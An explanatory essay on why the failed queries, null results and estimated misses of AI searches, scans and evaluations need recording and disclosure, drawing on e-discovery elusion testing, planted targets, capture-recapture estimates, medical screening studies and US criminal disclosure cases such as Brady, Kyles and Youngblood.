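# Recording what an AI system missed as a condition of relying on what it found

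## Why the value of a finding depends on what was missed

AI systems now scan source code for security flaws, compare photographs of suspects with police databases, sort documents in lawsuits, attempt unsolved problems in mathematics and test other AI systems for dangerous abilities. People then act on the findings. A programmer patches the code, a detective questions the person in the photograph, or a company releases the model. The output usually lists what the system found, but seldom includes much about the faults it missed, the tests that found nothing or the searches that crashed. Should people have to record and disclose those failures before anyone relies on the findings? Courts, scientific journals and regulators have all faced versions of this question about evidence.

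Suppose a scan of a program reports ten faults, all of them real. If the program contains 12 faults, the scan found 83% of them, and the owner can repair the ten and feel fairly safe. If it contains 200, the scan found 5%, and the program is nearly as unsafe after the repairs as before. The report is the same in both cases, so the owner cannot tell from it whether two faults remain or 190.

### Hits, misses and empty answers

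A *hit* is an item that the system reports, correctly or not. A *miss*, or false negative, is an item that was present but that the system did not report. *Precision* is the share of hits that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the items present that the system reported. The scan above has a precision of 100% on either program, but a recall of 83% on one and 5% on the other.

Precision is much easier to establish than recall, because someone can check the hits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mention that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and all of them turned out to be real. Precision was therefore perfect, but rechecking those 112 bugs would not show how many others the model missed.

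Even precision depends on agreeing what counts as an item. Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, gives an example from November 2026 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Anthropic's scanning service had just sent the project 45 reported vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, a precision of 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so for someone who wanted defects of any kind, precision was 91%.

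An empty answer is harder to interpret than a list of hits. Suppose the police run a suspect's photograph through a face search and it returns no candidates. The suspect may not be in the database, in which case the system worked correctly. Or the suspect's picture may be there and the system failed to match it, which is a miss. Either way, the officer sees the same empty list. It is a *null result*, meaning a completed test or study that did not find the effect, capability or fault it looked for.

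A *failed query* is any single search or run that returned nothing usable. The term covers both of those empty lists, as well as a search that crashed, that the system refused or that the officer abandoned halfway. A crash gives no evidence about the suspect. A clear example comes from *h1* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems. Sixteen runs at one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 125 in the online catalogue, all ended in timeout errors. Yet machines could solve the problem, since Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list it among those that another AI prover had settled. The sixteen timeouts were therefore informative about the prover but not about the problem, and *h1* sensibly counts such errors as failures.

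People learn about misses in two main settings. An *AI evaluation* is a structured test of what a model or system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, under conditions the tester chooses. A *deployment audit* examines a system already in use through its logs, its outputs and the outcomes of the cases it handled. Evaluators often know the right answers beforehand and can count the misses, but auditors usually don't know how many faults or faces there were to find, so they have to estimate recall.

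*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, May 2025) describes a small evaluation of OpenAI's o3, a model that is now old. Heelan had already found a security flaw by hand in part of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of the relevant code and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, while 28 reports described bugs that were not real (the published figures add up to 102). Because Heelan knew the flaw was there, the 66 reports of no bug count as misses. Without that knowledge, they would have suggested that the code was safe.

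### What failed queries do to a hit

Suppose each query independently has a 1% chance of producing a false hit. The chance that 100 queries produce no false hits is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. An investigator who runs 100 queries and reports a hit without mentioning the other 99 is therefore presenting something that would happen more often than not even if there were nothing to find.

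How much less the hit is worth depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular file contains a fault, and uses a scanner that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of clean files. A hit on that file is right about 99% of the time. Now suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that one of a hundred files contains a fault and a 50% chance that none does, scans them all and gets exactly one hit. Either the scanner caught the real fault, or there was no fault and it flagged a clean file, or it missed the real fault and flagged a clean file instead. The chances of these are in the ratio 45 to 50 to 5, so the hit is right only 45% of the time. The scanner is equally accurate in both cases, but the analyst had far less reason to suspect this file in the second, and readers can't know that if the report leaves out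 the 99 empty scans.

A long run of failures does not show that a hit is false, though. When Heelan gave o3 a larger body of code, about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in just 1 run out of 100. The other runs' output included a report of a second real flaw, which Heelan had not known about. A tool with low recall usually fails to report a given fault, whether or not the fault is real, so the number of failed queries is useful only if we also have some idea of how often the tool misses real faults. In Heelan's case, a programmer could confirm the flaw by following the path the model described through the code.

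### Three inferences from a finding

People tend to conclude from a finding that the item is real, that nothing else is there, and that the tool is good. They often don't separate these conclusions, but each needs a different record to support it.

Leaving out failed queries weakens the conclusion that the item is real, as the arithmetic shows, but only to the extent that nobody can check the item independently. Mathematics is the extreme case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean community then verified that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that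 it proves the stated theorem and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean's core. The number of failed attempts has no bearing on these checks. As Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

Most findings come with nothing like a certificate of correctness. A second look at two similar faces may just repeat the first mistake, and even in mathematics much of the output has no certificate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of new results in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 of them, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed to its model. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. For the rest, the number of problems posed matters a good deal, because if the model produced a convincing but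 wrong proof for even 1% of them, about 40 wrong proofs would be in circulation. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for work at the frontier.

Even if every finding from a scan is correct, whether anything else is there depends on what the scan missed. In early May 2026, for example, Anthropic's Mythos model found a single vulnerability in curl. The following month the project patched 18 in one release, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One of those dated from March 2001, so it was already in the code when the May scan ran. AISLE, a company that sells a rival AI tool, claims credit for six of the 18. Nine more fixes followed in the next release, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced another 22 for October, one of them rated high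 in severity. These counts can't be used to calculate the May scan's recall, since the code changed all summer and some of the later flaws may be newer than the scan. But anyone who took the single finding to mean that curl had no other vulnerabilities was wrong. Crashed runs can also lead to this mistake, because a list of hits doesn't show that a scan stopped before it reached half of the files.

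To conclude that the tool is good, one needs the whole set of attempts, including the null results and the failed queries. Tao complains that most public evidence about AI in mathematics suffers from selective reporting, where "successes are announced and failures are not", and that developers often don't disclose the number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's 372 results came from 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%, whereas an earlier OpenAI announcement had put the rate at 45%. A 9% success rate on open research problems is extraordinary, but a mathematician would want to know the figure before spending a month's budget on the model.

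A success rate can mislead even when every attempt is counted, unless the reader knows what kind of problems were attempted. *OEIS Open* (2026) ran several models once on each of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, with a cap of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% and GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, compared with a reported 9% for AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's specialised system. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's open problems for their interest and difficulty, and allowed $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other systems scored nothing. Both studies report every problem attempted and grade by computer-checked proof, yet a reader who saw only one would form a very different idea of what AI can do in mathematics from a reader who saw only the other.

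Cost works the same way. The run in which Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues add at once that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. They had made about a thousand runs, for just under $20,000 in all, and could not have known which would succeed. (Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the bug did not cost $20,000 either.)

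### From recording to relying

Four steps lead from a failure to a decision, and discussions of transparency often treat them as one. *Recording* is writing the failure down when it happens. *Retaining* is keeping that record and whatever a reader would need to make sense of it. *Disclosing* is giving it to the people who will use the finding, and *relying* is acting on the finding or citing it. Each step can go wrong even when the previous one went well. Heelan's software saved the results of all 100 runs, but by the time of writing Heelan had removed the file of code that the model had examined and had to regenerate it. OpenAI presumably still has the prompts behind its 372 results, but Leech and colleagues found that it had published the prompts for only ten. A detective may receive a full log of searches that found nothing and never open it.

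Under the proposal, anyone who runs an AI search, test or scan that others will act on would have to record and keep its failed queries and null results, along with an estimate of what it missed, and disclose all of this with the findings. Nobody could act on the findings or cite them until that record was available.

The second sentence of the proposal is a *reliance condition*, which goes well beyond what specialists in evaluation usually ask for. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a group of government AI institutes, calls for evaluators to state their purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It doesn't list null results or the number of failed runs. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* comes closer, calling for institutions to publish unfavourable results whenever the evaluation was sound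 and the result would change a reasonable reader's mind. It separates these from inconclusive results and from invalid ones, where the method was too weak to support any conclusion. But it expressly does not ask evaluators "to publish every disappointing run", so sixteen timeouts on an Erdős problem could well go unpublished. Neither document would bar the use of a finding whose record is missing. A reliance condition that did so might still have to exempt findings that anyone can check independently, such as a proof in Lean.

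## How to estimate what a system missed

The proposal asks only for an estimate of how many things a system missed, and it is possible to estimate that number without knowing what they were. An obvious objection is that nobody can record what nobody saw. This is true of each individual miss, since if the owner of a scanner knew which faults it had overlooked, those faults would already be on the list of findings.

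It is impossible to estimate what a system missed from its hits alone, however carefully someone checks them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Two collections can produce exactly the same hits even if everything the search left out is irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. Someone who looks only at the hits can't tell the two collections apart, so the only safe conclusion is that everything the search left out may be relevant.

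Searchers' own impressions of how much they have found are not much more reliable. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. About 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, which probably encouraged their belief that they had found most of it.

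A useful estimate needs new evidence. This can come from reading a sample of what the system rejected, planting items to see whether the system finds them, comparing the results of two searches, or waiting to see whether missed items turn up later.

### Sampling the discard set

The *discard set* is everything the system marked as irrelevant, and normally nobody reads it. To estimate the misses, someone reads all of a random sample from it and counts the relevant items. The relevant share is the *elusion rate*. Multiplying it by the size of the discard set gives the estimated number of misses.

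Lawyers often do this when one side in a lawsuit has to search its files and hand over the relevant documents. In a patent case between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL, the court appointed a special master, Philip Favro, to settle their disputes about emails. Favro, in *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, gives the figures. In March 2023 Deal Genius had a discard set of 590,706 documents, made up of those that four keyword searches had not matched and those that reviewers had rejected. It read a sample of 2,397 and found two relevant ones. (The searches used keywords rather than AI, but the arithmetic is the same for any system.)

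Two missed documents in a sample of 2,397 is an elusion rate of 0.083%, which is about 490 missed documents in a discard set of 590,706. This estimate is very uncertain because a sample could easily contain two by chance if the true rate were much lower or higher. The 95% range for the rate is about 0.01% to 0.3%, or roughly 60 to 1,780 missed documents. Favro estimated about 530 because the discard set had grown to 662,502 by June.

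Whether 490 misses is a lot depends on how many documents the search found. Deal Genius had just handed over 54 documents from the four searches. If those were all it had found, its recall was 54/(54 + 490), or about 10%, with a range of 3% to 47%. But Favro also mentions "well over two thousand" documents that Deal Genius had handed over late, after problems with its earlier searches. If we count 2,000 documents as found, recall is about 80%, with a range of 53% to 97%. The order gives no total, so we can't calculate the true recall, but an elusion rate of 0.08% is compatible with both figures.

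An elusion rate on its own can therefore make a poor search look excellent. In an extreme example from Grossman and Cormack, 1% of a collection is relevant, and a search that returns nothing has an elusion rate of 1%. That search would pass the 2% benchmark that Favro mentions as an example of what the parties to a lawsuit might agree on. The rate also falls when irrelevant documents are added to the discard set. Doubling the set this way halves the rate, even though the search has found nothing more. Deal Genius, for example, had exported the entire mailboxes of two employees, including emails from years that had nothing to do with the case.

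Suppose the sample had contained no relevant documents. If the true elusion rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen documents include no relevant ones is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a sample of n documents with no relevant ones shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For Deal Genius's sample, that limit is 3/2,397, or 0.125%, so the company could still have missed as many as about 740 documents. To show that it had missed fewer than 50, it would have had to read about 35,000 documents from the discard set without finding a relevant one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid method can do much better, even one that involves reading all the hits and using each result to choose the next document.

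Why did Deal Genius read 2,397 documents? Lawyers commonly use samples of about this size because statistical calculators associate them with a margin of error of 2%. Grossman and Cormack point out that this means 2% of the whole set, and not 2% of the relevant documents. In this case it would be about 11,800 documents either way, which is useless when the estimate is 490. (The range of 60 to 1,780 is narrower because it uses the fact that only two relevant documents turned up.)

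After the sampling, O2COOL asked for one more keyword search of the discard set. It returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. The sample covered only 0.4% of the discard set, so there was about an 89% chance that it would contain none of those 28. This result is therefore what we should expect, though Favro thought it cast doubt on the sampling. Favro's decision to order a further search was still sensible. It would add only 50 documents to read, and when relevant documents are this rare, a well-aimed search can retrieve them, while a random sample can do little more than suggest that they exist.

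The calculation assumes that the operator settled on the search before anyone read the sample, and that whoever reads the sample labels it correctly. If the operator adjusts the search to catch relevant documents found in the sample, the adjusted search needs a fresh sample. Correct labeling is harder to ensure. Readers who know that every document comes from the discard set expect them all to be irrelevant, so Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing hits with discarded documents and not telling the reader which is which. Even then, they report, when one competent team calls a set of documents relevant, a second team will agree about no more than 70% of them.

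A sample can also mislead if it leaves out documents that people have already reviewed. In many AI-assisted reviews, the system ranks the documents, people read those at the top, and the lawyers then sample only the unread ones. That sample can't include relevant documents that reviewers rejected by mistake. In *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, Douglas Forrest gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers accept 250,000 and reject 750,000, and nobody reads the other four million. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. But samples of the reviewed documents show that only 225,000 of the accepted ones are relevant, as are 300,000 of the rejected ones, so recall is actually 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

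Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and chose the numbers to make the point. But the article also cites a 2024 comparison on a real review of 169,000 documents, in which sampling only the unread pile overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. Courts handling lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices have since told defendants to sample all three piles.

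### Planted targets

A *planted target* is a known item that a tester hides in the material to see whether the system finds it. If a tester plants 40 faults in a program and a scanner reports 31 of them, the scanner's estimated recall is 31/40, or 78%. With only 40 targets, the 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 88%. The tester can use this recall to estimate how many real faults the scanner missed. If the scanner also reported 93 real faults, and it finds real faults at the same rate as planted ones, the program had about 120 real faults and the scanner missed about 27. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead gives between 13 and 57 missed faults.

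This method avoids reading thousands of irrelevant items, and the tester knows the right answers. But it assumes that the scanner is as likely to find a planted fault as a real one, and the range of 62% to 88% doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

Planted faults may well be easier to find than real ones. Testers can plant only the kinds of fault they know about, and the system may miss other kinds. Their placement also matters. In Heelan's test, o3 found the known flaw far less often when it had more code to read, so a tester who planted that flaw in a short file would badly overestimate the model's recall on whole programs.

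Breast cancer screening offers better evidence, because some cancers show up only after a woman's screening result was clear. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one AI model gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers caught at screening, but to only 44.5% of those that surfaced later. A tester who measured the model's recall on cancers caught at screening would therefore greatly overestimate its recall on the cancers that radiologists tend to miss. The tester could also overrate an upgrade. The model's previous version had given its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers caught at screening and 45.0% of the later ones, so the new version was better only at finding cancers that radiologists had already found.

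Some of the later cancers were probably impossible to see at the time. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the scans of 46 women whose cancer had appeared after a clear result, and judged that 41% of the scans had shown no sign of it. If we remove 41% of the later cancers and assume that the model gave none of those removed its highest score, the share with the highest score rises from 44.5% to about 75%, which is still well below 93.5%.

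Planted items can also be too hard. A tester who wants to be rigorous may plant only subtle faults. Real items also often come with clues that planted ones lack. A relevant email usually belongs to a thread of other relevant emails, so a system that finds one can find the rest, but a planted email has no such thread. Some testers make more targets by slightly altering known items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to calculate a guarantee from such a test, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of alteration that the tester declared beforehand.

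A more realistic test can be made by running the scanner on an old version of a program to see whether it finds the real faults that developers later fixed. However, an AI model's training data may have included descriptions of those faults, in which case its results partly reflect memorization.

### Two independent searches

Suppose one scanner finds 60 real faults in a program and a second finds 50, including 30 that the first also found. The first scanner found 30 of the second one's 50 faults, which suggests it finds about 60% of all faults. Since it found 60, there should be about 100 in total. Together the scanners found 80 different faults (60 + 50 − 30), so there should be about 20 that neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

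The estimated total is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap: 60 × 50/30 = 100. This method doesn't require anyone to read a discard set or invent faults, but someone has to check that the findings are real and decide when two reports describe the same fault. The overlap must also be reasonably large. Even with an overlap of 30, chance alone gives the total a standard error of about eight.

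The method's main weakness is that it assumes the two searches are independent, meaning a fault the first scanner missed is no harder for the second to find than any other. Suppose the program contains 200 faults, and neither scanner can detect 100 of them. The scanners find 60 and 50 of the other 100, with 30 in common. These results are identical to those in the first example, so the method again estimates that there are 20 faults neither scanner found, but the true number is 120.

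The faults needn't be completely invisible for this to happen. Suppose that 100 faults are easy and each scanner finds 90% of them, while another 100 are hard and each scanner finds 10%. Each scanner will then report about 100 faults, and about 82 of those will appear in both reports. The formula gives a total of 122. Since the scanners found 118 different faults between them, the estimate implies that only four remain, when 82 actually do. The overlap is large because both scanners are good at finding the same faults.

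Running one model twice is therefore a poor substitute for two independent searches, and two models trained on similar data may not be much better. Even a human and a machine can miss the same things. If the mammography model's mistakes had been independent of the radiologists', it would have given its highest score to about the same share of the cancers they caught as of those they missed.

If one scanner specialises in memory errors and the other in faulty password checks, they will find few of the same faults, and the formula will instead give far too high a total. This error is easier to spot than an underestimate, because anyone can compare the kinds of fault on the two lists. Where the scanners work in similar ways, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

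### Waiting for later outcomes

Later events sometimes reveal what a system missed. A patient with a clear scan turns out to have cancer, or someone breaks into a program through a flaw that the scanner didn't report. An auditor can check all the cancers or flaws that later came to light against the system's output and count how many it had flagged.

This works only if the auditor follows up cases the system did not flag as well as those it did. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alarm goes off for 60 of them and misses the other 40, so its recall, the share of cases it catches, is 60%. If doctors test only the patients with an alarm, they find just those 60 cases, and recall appears to be 100%. If they also test 5% of the remaining patients, they will find about two more cases, and recall appears to be 60/62, or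 97%.

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a sepsis alarm in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Outside researchers later published disappointing results, including a well-known validation study in 2021. These studies usually measure the chance that the alarm gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, where 50% is no better than chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools independent results covering more than 900,000 patients and reports 65%.

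Epic has since replaced the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version in live use at four US health systems. They applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 hospital visits, whether or not the alarm had gone off. The new version did better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases, which means they chose the 40% miss rate. At that setting, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Of the scores the model calculated in the four hours before sepsis set in, only 25% to 44% were high enough to raise an alarm.

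Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who already had sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. Epic advises excluding them because early scores are unreliable, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the alarm will miss should include them. If we count them all as misses, recall falls from 60% to between 42% and 54%.

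An alarm in live use can also affect the outcome used to test it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had, among other things, taken a culture and given antibiotics. Doctors may be more likely to do so after an alarm, which would make the alarm look better than it is. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the same model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing doctors the scores. At one threshold, the model caught 82.4% of cases and missed about 1,030, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

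A count of sepsis cases under three standard definitions gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366. A hospital could therefore record considerably fewer misses just by choosing a narrower definition, so anyone estimating misses has to state which definition they used.

Outcomes can also make a system look worse than it was. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. They counted cancers diagnosed after a clear result, either before the next screening or within two years, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Recall was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. These figures treat every later cancer as a miss, but radiologists in the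 study of 46 such cancers classed only 17% as clear misses. Others had shown faint signs, and some may not have existed at the time of screening, as with the later flaws in curl.

The comparison between the two groups in the Swedish trial is still fair because the same problem affects both. But follow-up is slow. The last woman joined in December 2022 and the results appeared in January 2026, by which time a software company would have replaced its AI model several times. Follow-up also never reveals some misses, such as a flaw that nobody finds or a relevant email that stays on the other side's server.

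### Recall in AI document review

According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), document review is the only legal use of AI with a real body of evidence behind it. Most of that evidence concerns older systems, which learn from documents that people have labelled. Studies of generative AI, which follows written instructions instead, are more recent, and the people who run them often have an interest in the result.

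In Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, lawyers tested a generative AI tool called aiR, made by the company Relativity, on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier case. The published version gives a recall of 83.9% and a precision of 84.7%, measured against the decisions of human reviewers. (An advance excerpt had put recall at 89%.)

Keeling's law firm, Redgrave, ran a larger test in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Keeling reports in *Results Are In*, published on Relativity's own website, that aiR found 88% of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 people working with Relativity's older system found 64%. aiR's precision was lower, at 29% against 39%, but it needed 18 hours of a lawyer's time instead of 1,123.

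These figures come from a random sample of 1,000 documents. An expert who didn't know what either method had decided judged 73 of them relevant. The AI had found 64 of the 73 and the team had found 47. With so few relevant documents, the 95% ranges are wide, at 78% to 94% for the AI and 52% to 75% for the team.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data and argue that the comparison is unfair. A document counted as found by the team only if the older system had put it forward and a junior lawyer had then accepted it, while the AI's choices counted without any such check. When Cormack and Grossman applied the junior lawyers' decisions to both methods, recall was 64% for the older system and 59.5% for the AI. Without those decisions, it was 97.2% and 88%. The older system reached 97.2% only by putting forward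 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, while the AI had flagged roughly a fifth. Cormack and Grossman found that the two performed about equally well when compared at the same number of documents.

They have an interest too, since they hold a patent on a rival method, which did as well as the AI in their analysis. But their main criticism seems right. The 64% mostly reflects disagreement between people. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the lawyers had accepted. Redgrave's test is good evidence that aiR found most of what this expert would have wanted, with far less work, but weak evidence that the older system was worse at finding documents.

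The test also produced a real example of sampling from the wrong set of documents. The older system's own check sampled only the documents the system had set aside, found nothing relevant and reported a recall of 100%, although by the expert's standard the review had missed more than a third of the relevant documents. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the check could not detect relevant documents that the junior lawyers had read and rejected.

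The expert also missed some relevant documents. After the blind review, Redgrave showed the expert the AI's reasons for flagging 151 documents that the expert had marked as irrelevant, and the expert changed ten of them to relevant. So the original review had missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron notes that the AI may have persuaded the expert rather than corrected a mistake, and that nobody tested whether its reasons would have changed the expert's mind about documents marked as relevant. Nobody rechecked the documents that the expert and the AI both rejected, so the test can't detect relevant documents that both missed.

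A good check doesn't have to take much work. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used Claude Opus 5.5 to decide which studies were worth reading. An engineer who had no part in writing the review then went through a random sample of 322 titles and abstracts without seeing Claude's decisions. The engineer would have kept 53 of them, and Claude had rejected two of those, a miss rate of 3.8%. Because 53 is a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

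## What criminal law requires to be recorded and disclosed

Outsiders can't estimate what a search missed unless the people who ran it kept a record and will share it. Prosecutors often have reason not to share it, because a witness who failed to recognise the defendant may lose them the case. The defence may never learn that the police asked that witness. The American constitutional rule covers what prosecutors must hand over, while the English rules also cover what the police must record, including enquiries that found nothing.

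### The American duty to disclose

Two men, Brady and Boblit, took part in a robbery in Maryland that ended in murder. Brady admitted taking part but said that Boblit had killed the victim. Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but held back the one in which Boblit admitted the killing, and Brady received a death sentence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the prosecution violates due process if it withholds favourable evidence that the defence has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment, even if it acted in good faith.

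Later cases dropped the need for a request. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Strickler v. Greene* (1999) lists three elements of a violation. The evidence must favour the accused, either by pointing to innocence or by discrediting a witness; the state must have suppressed it, deliberately or not; and the suppression must have caused prejudice. In Strickler's case, the prosecutor had opened the whole file to the defence, but it lacked a detective's notes that cast serious doubt on an eyewitness. The Court agreed that the notes were favourable, but it found no prejudice because the other evidence was strong, and it upheld the death sentence.

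Prejudice depends on *materiality*, meaning whether the undisclosed information matters enough to count legally. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Bagley* (1985), the defence had asked about any deals with witnesses. The government disclosed none and supplied sworn statements in which its two main witnesses denied that anyone had promised them a reward. But both had signed contracts to provide information for payment, and each later received $300. The prosecutor had not known about the contracts. Under the test that came out of the case, evidence is material if there is a "reasonable probability" that disclosing it would have changed the result. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court added that a defendant need not show that disclosure would probably have led to an acquittal, only that the suppression undermines confidence in the verdict.

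Part of the dispute in *Kyles* was about a null result. In 1984 a man shot a woman dead in a supermarket car park in New Orleans and drove off in her car. The police thought the killer might have left his own car behind, so that evening they wrote down the licence numbers of the cars still parked there. Curtis Kyles's car was not on the list. At Kyles's trial the prosecutors nevertheless argued that a grainy photograph of the scene showed his car, and they never gave the defence the list. The jury convicted Kyles, and he was sentenced to death.

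Louisiana later argued that the list didn't help Kyles, because he could have moved the car earlier and because the police had not claimed to list every car. The second argument is about recall. The absence of Kyles's number is good evidence that his car wasn't there if the officers wrote down nearly all the cars, but weak evidence if they wrote down only half. The Court replied that these arguments affect the list's weight, not whether it favours Kyles. It added that an incomplete list would have helped the defence show that the investigation was careless.

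The list would probably not have won Kyles a new trial by itself. But the police had also withheld eyewitness statements and several contradictory accounts from their main informant, and the Court held, by five votes to four, that judges must weigh suppressed evidence together. For example, suppose a jury would be 95% sure of guilt, which is odds of 19 to 1, and each undisclosed item would halve those odds. One item would reduce the jury's confidence only to about 90%, so a prosecutor who considered the items one at a time could dismiss each of them, but four independent items would reduce it to about 54%.

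Louisiana also asked the Court to excuse prosecutors for not disclosing evidence that only the police had known about. The Court refused and held that prosecutors have a duty to learn of favourable evidence known to anyone acting for the government in the case. Otherwise the police could decide what the defence sees by not telling the prosecutor. The duty covers null results too. In 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court gave Juan Smith a new murder trial because the state had not disclosed that its eyewitness had said soon after the killings that he couldn't identify any of the attackers.

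The materiality test is weak because prosecutors apply it first, to evidence the defense has not seen. A prosecutor convinced of the defendant's guilt will naturally think that few documents could change the result. The Court in *Kyles* expected careful prosecutors to disclose evidence when in doubt, but it declined to require them to open their files. Even when prosecutors do open their files, the defense will not find anything there that the police left out, as Strickler's lawyers discovered.

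### When the evidence no longer exists

American constitutional law demands much less when the police have lost or destroyed evidence. In the early 1980s, California police tested drivers' breath with a machine called the Intoxilyzer without keeping samples. Several drivers argued that keeping samples was technically possible and would have allowed them to challenge the readings. A California appeal court agreed and ruled the readings inadmissible. The ruling in effect imposed a reliance condition, because the police could use the machine's finding only if they had preserved the means of checking it.

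In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. It held that any constitutional duty to preserve evidence applies only if the evidence's value to the defence was apparent before it was destroyed and the defendant could not replace it by other reasonable means. The breath samples met neither requirement. The machine had to give two readings within 0.02 of each other, and operators calibrated it every week. Defendants could see the calibration results and obtain part of the calibration samples.

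That reasoning is sensible for a machine that measures one quantity and that technicians regularly test against known samples, which work much like planted targets. It is less convincing for a system whose accuracy varies with the input. A weekly test on clear photographs would reveal little about how well a face search worked on one blurred picture, so the defence would need the record of that search.

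Four years later the Court went further. In October 1983 a man abducted and assaulted a ten-year-old boy in Arizona. The police refrigerated the swabs a doctor had taken but not the boy's clothing. The boy picked Larry Youngblood out of a set of photographs. A laboratory test of a swab detected no substances that could show the attacker's blood group. That test and later tests of the deteriorated clothing were failed queries, since they gave no information about whether Youngblood was the attacker. Experts testified that prompt tests on properly stored samples might have cleared him, but the jury convicted him.

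The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). It held that failing to preserve "potentially useful evidence" violates due process only if the defendant can show that the police acted in bad faith. In this case, it called their conduct negligent at worst. The majority didn't want to make the police keep everything that might conceivably matter. It also said that the police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test.

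Justice Stevens agreed with the result for a different reason. The trial judge had told the jurors that if the state had lost evidence, they could infer that the truth was against the state's interest. They convicted Youngblood anyway, which Stevens took as a sign that the other evidence was overwhelming and the lost evidence immaterial. He was wrong. According to the Innocence Project's *Larry Youngblood*, new DNA technology allowed the police to test the degraded samples in 2000, and the results cleared Youngblood. The profile matched another man, who was convicted in 2002. An instruction that lets jurors hold missing records against whoever lost them is therefore a weak safeguard if they already find the rest of the evidence persuasive.

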